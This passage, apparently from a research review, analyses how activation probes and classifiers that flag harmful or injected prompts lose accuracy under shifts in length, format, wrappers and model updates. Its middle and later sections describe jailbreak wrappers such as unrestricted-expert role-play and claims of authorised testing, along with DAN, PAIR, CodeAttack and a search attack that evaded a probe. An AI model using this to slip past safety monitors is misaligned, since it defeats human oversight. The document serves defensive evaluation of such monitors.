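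Moving a request changes both the text before it and its distance from the end of the prompt. Four versions of the prompt separate these effects: no added text, text only before the request, text only after it, and text on both sides. Text before the request can change the activations at the request's tokens. Text after the request can't change those activations, but it can affect a probe that reads a later token or averages over the prompt. Comparing the request's activations with and without text after it also checks the software. If they differ by more than rounding error, something else in the prompt has changed.

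In longer conversations, a request has to make sense without the earlier turns, or moving it will change its meaning. Each harmful request also needs a harmless control in exactly the same place. Comparing the final token sequences shows whether anything besides the intended change differs. Kale and Vishwanath checked their injections this way by inserting the attack text into a clean run, and the result matched the attacked prompt token for token in 85% to 89% of cases. The comparison is also useful for system prompts, because a template may insert default text when the operator supplies none.

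### From sensitivity to errors in real traffic

A probe can be very sensitive to a feature that rarely occurs. Estimating how much the feature raises the false-alarm rate therefore also requires a sample of real traffic, to measure how common the feature is. Suppose the test shows that adding a code block pushes 4% of harmless requests over the threshold. If 10% of harmless traffic contains code blocks, they add 0.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, which would be serious for a probe meant to stay below 1%. If only 0.1% contains them, they add 0.004 points.

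Kale and Vishwanath had no such sample for harmless instructions in tool outputs, so they call their estimates of second checks projections rather than measurements.

A missed attack's length, format or position didn't necessarily cause the miss. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, Luo and colleagues' filter missed 85% of the jailbreaks that had worked on the model. They estimate that 53% of these misses would have happened even without the jailbreak template.

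An operator can look for the cause of real errors by taking logged misses and false alarms, removing the feature being tested while keeping the request, and scoring them again. If a missed attack now exceeds the threshold, its original score depended on that feature. The operator should do the same with a random sample of correct decisions, because removing the feature may create new errors there. This method covers only the errors someone has found, and missed attacks are much harder to find than false alarms because nothing flagged them.

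## How shifted scores become missed attacks and false alarms

A change in length or layout matters to an operator only if it moves a prompt's score across the threshold. The same change can cause missed attacks, false alarms or no errors, depending on whether it raises or lowers scores and which prompts it affects.

### One probe under four shifts

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for attacks follow the same curve centred on 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and misses 25% of attacks. If the means are d standard deviations apart, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With d = 3, AUROC is 0.983.

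Now suppose prompts start to arrive in a new format and the operator keeps the old threshold.

| Effect of the new format | False alarms | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 0.8 | 6.3% | 7% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.8 | 0.09% | 55% | 0.983 |
| Only attack scores fall by 0.8 | 1% | 55% | 0.940 |
| Only harmless scores rise by 0.8 | 6.3% | 25% | 0.940 |

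With 1,000 attacks among a million prompts, the original probe catches 750 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms. If every score rises, it catches 930 attacks but raises about 63,400 false alarms. If every score falls, it catches only 450 attacks and raises about 900 false alarms. An operator who monitors only the number of flags might mistake this drop in flags for an improvement.

Moving the threshold by 0.8 restores the original error rates after either uniform shift. When only attack scores fall, no threshold can restore both error rates. The old threshold still gives 1% false alarms because the harmless scores haven't moved, but lowering it until the probe again catches 75% of attacks would raise false alarms to 6.3%. AUROC does reveal this problem, but its fall from 0.983 to 0.940 looks small given that misses more than double at the old threshold.

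A shift leaves AUROC unchanged only if it applies to every prompt. If half of all prompts use the new format and their scores rise by 0.8, some harmless prompts in the new format score higher than some attacks in the old one. AUROC over all prompts then falls to 0.976, although the ranking within each format hasn't changed.

### Thresholds on new prompts

In practice, probes often flag far more harmless prompts than their thresholds should allow. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the ToxicChat prompts. Another detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged 11.6%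 to 27.2%, depending on the chat model.

The choice of calibration data probably contributed. The linear probe had learned to give such prompts low scores, since 300 of the 800 harmless prompts used to train it also came from Dolly. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the false alarm rate came closer to the target, but the detectors missed most attacks of some types, in some cases despite a high AUROC.

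The mismatch can be larger for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe with a 1% threshold flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The early-layer probe flagged 7% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 1% of the OR-Bench sample, but it caught only 21% of plain harmful requests, while the middle-layer probe caught 89%.

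*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also used OR-Bench as its source of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A probe's false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how much of the harmless traffic concerns sensitive subjects. The probes used the default threshold of σ(s) = 0.5, which nobody had calibrated to a target rate, so these results don't show a 1% guarantee failing.

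The same probes also missed attacks when the dataset changed. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, their training set, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower. A length shortcut probably didn't cause this, since character count barely separated safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest (AUROC 0.508). OR-Bench prompts could still differ in length or layout in ways that change the activations.

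A badly placed threshold can make the better of two probes look worse. In new applications, matched training made Kale and Vishwanath's probe miss many more plain-text attacks at the default threshold. It also improved how well the probe ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins, raising AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

### The same prompts in an updated model

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports shifts much like those in the worked example. Shire and Kim kept the prompts, the probe and its 1% threshold fixed and replaced the language model with a related version, such as the chat model built from a base model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset and fell by more than half in one.

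In the most extreme case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In the one case where false alarms fell sharply, the detection rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% after the update, while AUROC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973).

Shire and Kim recalculated each false-alarm rate using only the changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 tests, and in 46 when they used only the change in the mean. A uniform shift like the one in the example therefore explains much of the problem, but the spread of real scores changes too.

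Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases Shire and Kim tested. The stored prompts must actually be harmless, though. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of them with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Those ten made up the full 1% of stored prompts allowed above the threshold, so the threshold rose above the scores of almost all other prompts.

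Three of the updates also changed the text around the user's message. When OLMo-2 went from raw text to a chat template, the probe flagged about ten times as many of XSTest's harmless prompts as before. When an update to Llama-3 added a default system message, the probe flagged about five times as many. These increases may partly reflect the format, but the models' weights changed at the same time, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

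None of these studies isolates length, format or position as the cause of the errors. New datasets also differ in topic and wording, and Shire and Kim mostly changed the model rather than the prompts. The results show that a threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks prompts well, but many kinds of change could cause this.

### Holding out whole datasets

Rankings can also deteriorate. The leave-one-dataset-out test by Fomin, which holds each dataset out of training in turn, lowered AUROC on four language models.

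| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A small drop in AUROC can mean many more missed attacks. If the scores followed the bell curves of the worked example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.996 would catch about 92% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.912 would catch about 34%.

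Part of the fall in held-out AUROC may come from score shifts between datasets. The figure combines scores from a different probe for each dataset. A shift in one dataset's scores therefore lowers the combined AUROC even if the ranking within that dataset is intact, as in the mixture of two formats. Most of the datasets contain only one class of prompt, so they have no internal ranking to measure.

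Accuracy can also fall on datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. On one dataset where half the prompts are malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it didn't. On another mixed dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on its training sources changed the held-out results by only −1.75 to +0.7 points. The results also depend on the language model. When InjecAgent was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both probes were tested on the same texts, so layout alone can't explain the difference.

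In the worst case, no threshold works. When Biswas tested text-only prompt-injection detectors on instructions hidden in documents, one, ProtectAI-v2, scored harmless documents so high that a 1% false-alarm rate required a threshold at the very top of the scale. It then missed 98.3% of the attacks in one test set and 99.3% in another. A language model acting as a judge had its threshold in the wrong place, but recalibration could help because the judge still separated attacks from harmless documents.

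### An audit of wrapped requests

Luo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of added text by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same requests with and without a jailbreak wrapper. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and put each into one of five wrappers:

- a role-play in which the model is an unrestricted expert
- a claim that an authorised test overrides the usual refusals
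- an instruction to simulate an assistant without safety filters
- an opening sentence of a compliant answer, which the model must continue
- a claim that the request is for security research

Each wrapper contained 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, so the wrapper itself gave no clue to the label.

The audit tested a score based on attention, not a linear probe on activations. Such detectors usually measure attention to tokens whose position depends on the prompt, so a wrapper can change both the content and where attention is measured. To keep the position constant, Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors into the system prompt, before the user's text. They measured attention from the last token to these vectors in 20 attention heads. A classifier built from decision trees, trained on 2,000 prompts from another dataset, converted the measurements into a score between 0 and 1.

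The wrappers lowered AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803, and the number of harmful requests that produced a harmful reply rose from 5 to 27 out of 100. Under the bell-curve assumption, the distance between the two groups shrank from about 2.15 to 1.21 standard deviations. This drop is slightly larger than the 0.8 in the worked example.

Average scores fell for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. The same shift may still have affected both groups, because harmless scores near zero have little room to fall. A common shift would not reduce AUROC, however, so it can't be the whole explanation. The figure of 0.803 combines five wrappers, and part of the loss could come from wrappers that shift scores by different amounts.

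### What the fixed measurement point shows

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with other internal measurements and with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

| Measurement | AUROC, plain requests | AUROC, wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the learned vectors | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Attention to three rare tokens in the system part | 0.961 | 0.760 |
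| Attention in the system part, with nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 |
| Attention to the whole system part | 0.956 | 0.828 |
| Signs of refusal at the last token, across layers | 0.894 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.875 | 0.840 |

Because the fall occurs at a fixed point, a change in where the attention is measured can't be the only cause. Read position could still explain the fall in another way. The attention comes from the last token, where added text could weaken the information about harm, just as it could for a harmfulness probe that reads there.

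Most one-token harmfulness probes already read a fixed place in the chat template, so standardizing the measurement point would not protect them. The audit also took no measurements at the request's own tokens, so it doesn't show whether a probe that reads those tokens would keep its ranking when a wrapper is added.

Competition for attention could also contribute. The attention weights from a token add up to 1, so a longer user message leaves less attention for the system part, whose share fell from 38.3% to 22.5% with the wrappers. Luo and colleagues corrected for this when they examined which attacks succeeded, and their conclusion held. They don't report the same correction for the fall from 0.936 to 0.803, so competition could still explain some of it.

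Their finding that prompt length explains little of the variance in scores has a similar limitation, because it leaves out the difference in length between plain and wrapped prompts.

### Which attacks got through

Successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones. Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), so in 78% of pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the successful one scored as less harmful. The ranking was also reversed for plain requests, with an AUROC of 0.128. This suggests that the wrappers didn't cause the reversal, though only five plain requests had succeeded.

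One possible reason for the reversal is that the model refuses requests it represents as clearly harmful, so it answers only those that it represents as mild and the detector scores as mild. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a wrapper may weaken the features the score depends on and separately change whether the model complies. The reversal did not appear on Mistral, which complied with 70% of the wrapped requests. There, the AUROC for success was 0.491, about chance.

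Luo and colleagues then set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. It caught 55 of the 100 plain harmful requests and 35 of the wrapped ones. Of those 35, 31 were attacks that had failed anyway. The filter stopped only 4 of the 27 successful attacks and let 23 through, which they divided as follows:

| Reason the attack got through | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The score was too low even without a wrapper | 53% | 12 |
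| The wrapper lowered scores in general | 23% | 5 |
| The score ranked successful attacks below failed ones | 24% | 6 |

The last row comes from comparing the score with a hypothetical one that was equally strong overall but whose ranking had no relation to success. The shares are rough because they describe so few attacks, and differences between the wrappers account for part of the last row's share. The shares also depend on the threshold. With a target of 10% false alarms, 19 successful attacks got through, and the reversed ranking accounted for 53% of them.

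Luo and colleagues set their filter's threshold on prompts from another dataset, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate. Every JailbreakBench prompt scored below that threshold, so the filter caught no attacks. When they set the threshold on harmless JailbreakBench prompts instead, the filter did catch attacks, but it caught failed ones more often than successful ones.

### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

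In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used new kinds of prompts to test whether the score still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, whether its probabilities were accurate, and whether the old threshold still worked. They measured the threshold's performance with F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Average error in probabilities | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
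|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Translated from English and back | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

They conclude that distribution shift damages calibration and threshold transfer before it damages ranking. The WildJailbreak result supports this less strongly than it seems, because F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. When they gave harmful and harmless prompts equal weight in every dataset, a threshold from the original data had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible threshold's 0.796. The strict 1% threshold did transfer badly, detecting only 3% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak.

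The conclusion also depends on the type of classifier. Two linear classifiers matched the decision trees on the original source, with an AUROC of about 0.98. On the shifted datasets, their average AUROCs fell to 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the decision trees. For the linear classifiers, the ranking itself had largely failed. Most harmfulness probes are also linear, although they use activations instead of attention weights.

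### How much nuisance variables can explain

No study has divided the errors on new attacks among length, layout, vocabulary, topic and a weaker harm signal. In the audit, 53% of the leaked attacks would have got through without a wrapper, so the wrappers can account for at most roughly 47%. Length and layout can account for only part of that share, because the wrappers also contained role-play, false claims and instructions to comply. Nuisance features might still have contributed to the other 53%, because the unwrapped requests differed in style from the training prompts.

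There is good evidence that some attacks weaken the harm signal itself. *HARC* (2026) measured how strongly three kinds of jailbreak activated a model's harmfulness and refusal directions while it processed the prompt. DAN, a role-play template, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, weakened the harmfulness signal but activated refusal. CodeAttack suppressed both and made the prompts look much like harmless ones. DAN-style templates are often long, so a long wrapper doesn't always hide the harm.

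The harmfulness signal returned once the model began its reply, strongly for DAN and PAIR and moderately for CodeAttack, so the model had retained some information about harm. A probe that scores only the prompt could still miss these attacks.

An attacker can also lower a probe's score without changing the request. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a search program placed combinations of 30 framing sentences before each harmful request and kept only those that evaded the probe. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded every time. The attacked prompts scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain requests, and even the highest-scoring one was well below the threshold. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the search found a prompt that evaded the probe for 52 of 100 requests. These attacks rely on knowing the probe, so ordinary added text should lower scores much less. The framing sentences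 also changed the prompt's meaning as well as its length.

Vocabulary explains much of what probes detect. Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or put into jailbreak wrappers. In all 15 models, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs ranked harm better than Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Linear probes at the end of the instruction did only about as well as classifiers based on a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. Such probes may fail on a new attack that uses different words, even if its length and layout are familiar.

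Sensitive topics and alarming words are also the most likely explanation for many false alarms on short prompts. The probes trained on XSTest flagged about a third of harmless prompts that sounded harmful but almost no ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues had also found that harmless sentences modelled on harmful requests caused many false alarms. Length explains neither result well, because it didn't predict the label in XSTest, and Wang and colleagues' harmless sentences kept the length of the requests they were modelled on.

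In the Gemini tests, dilution explains most of the averaging linear probe's misses on long attacks. Vocabulary and topic can't explain these misses, because a probe with a different pooling rule caught nearly all of the same prompts.

For wrapped requests, the explanations for a missed attack overlap. A long wrapper may draw the model's attention away from the request, which weakens the harm signal in the last activation. Length would then cause the miss by weakening the signal, so a study that attributed one share of misses to length and a separate share to weak signals would count the same error twice.
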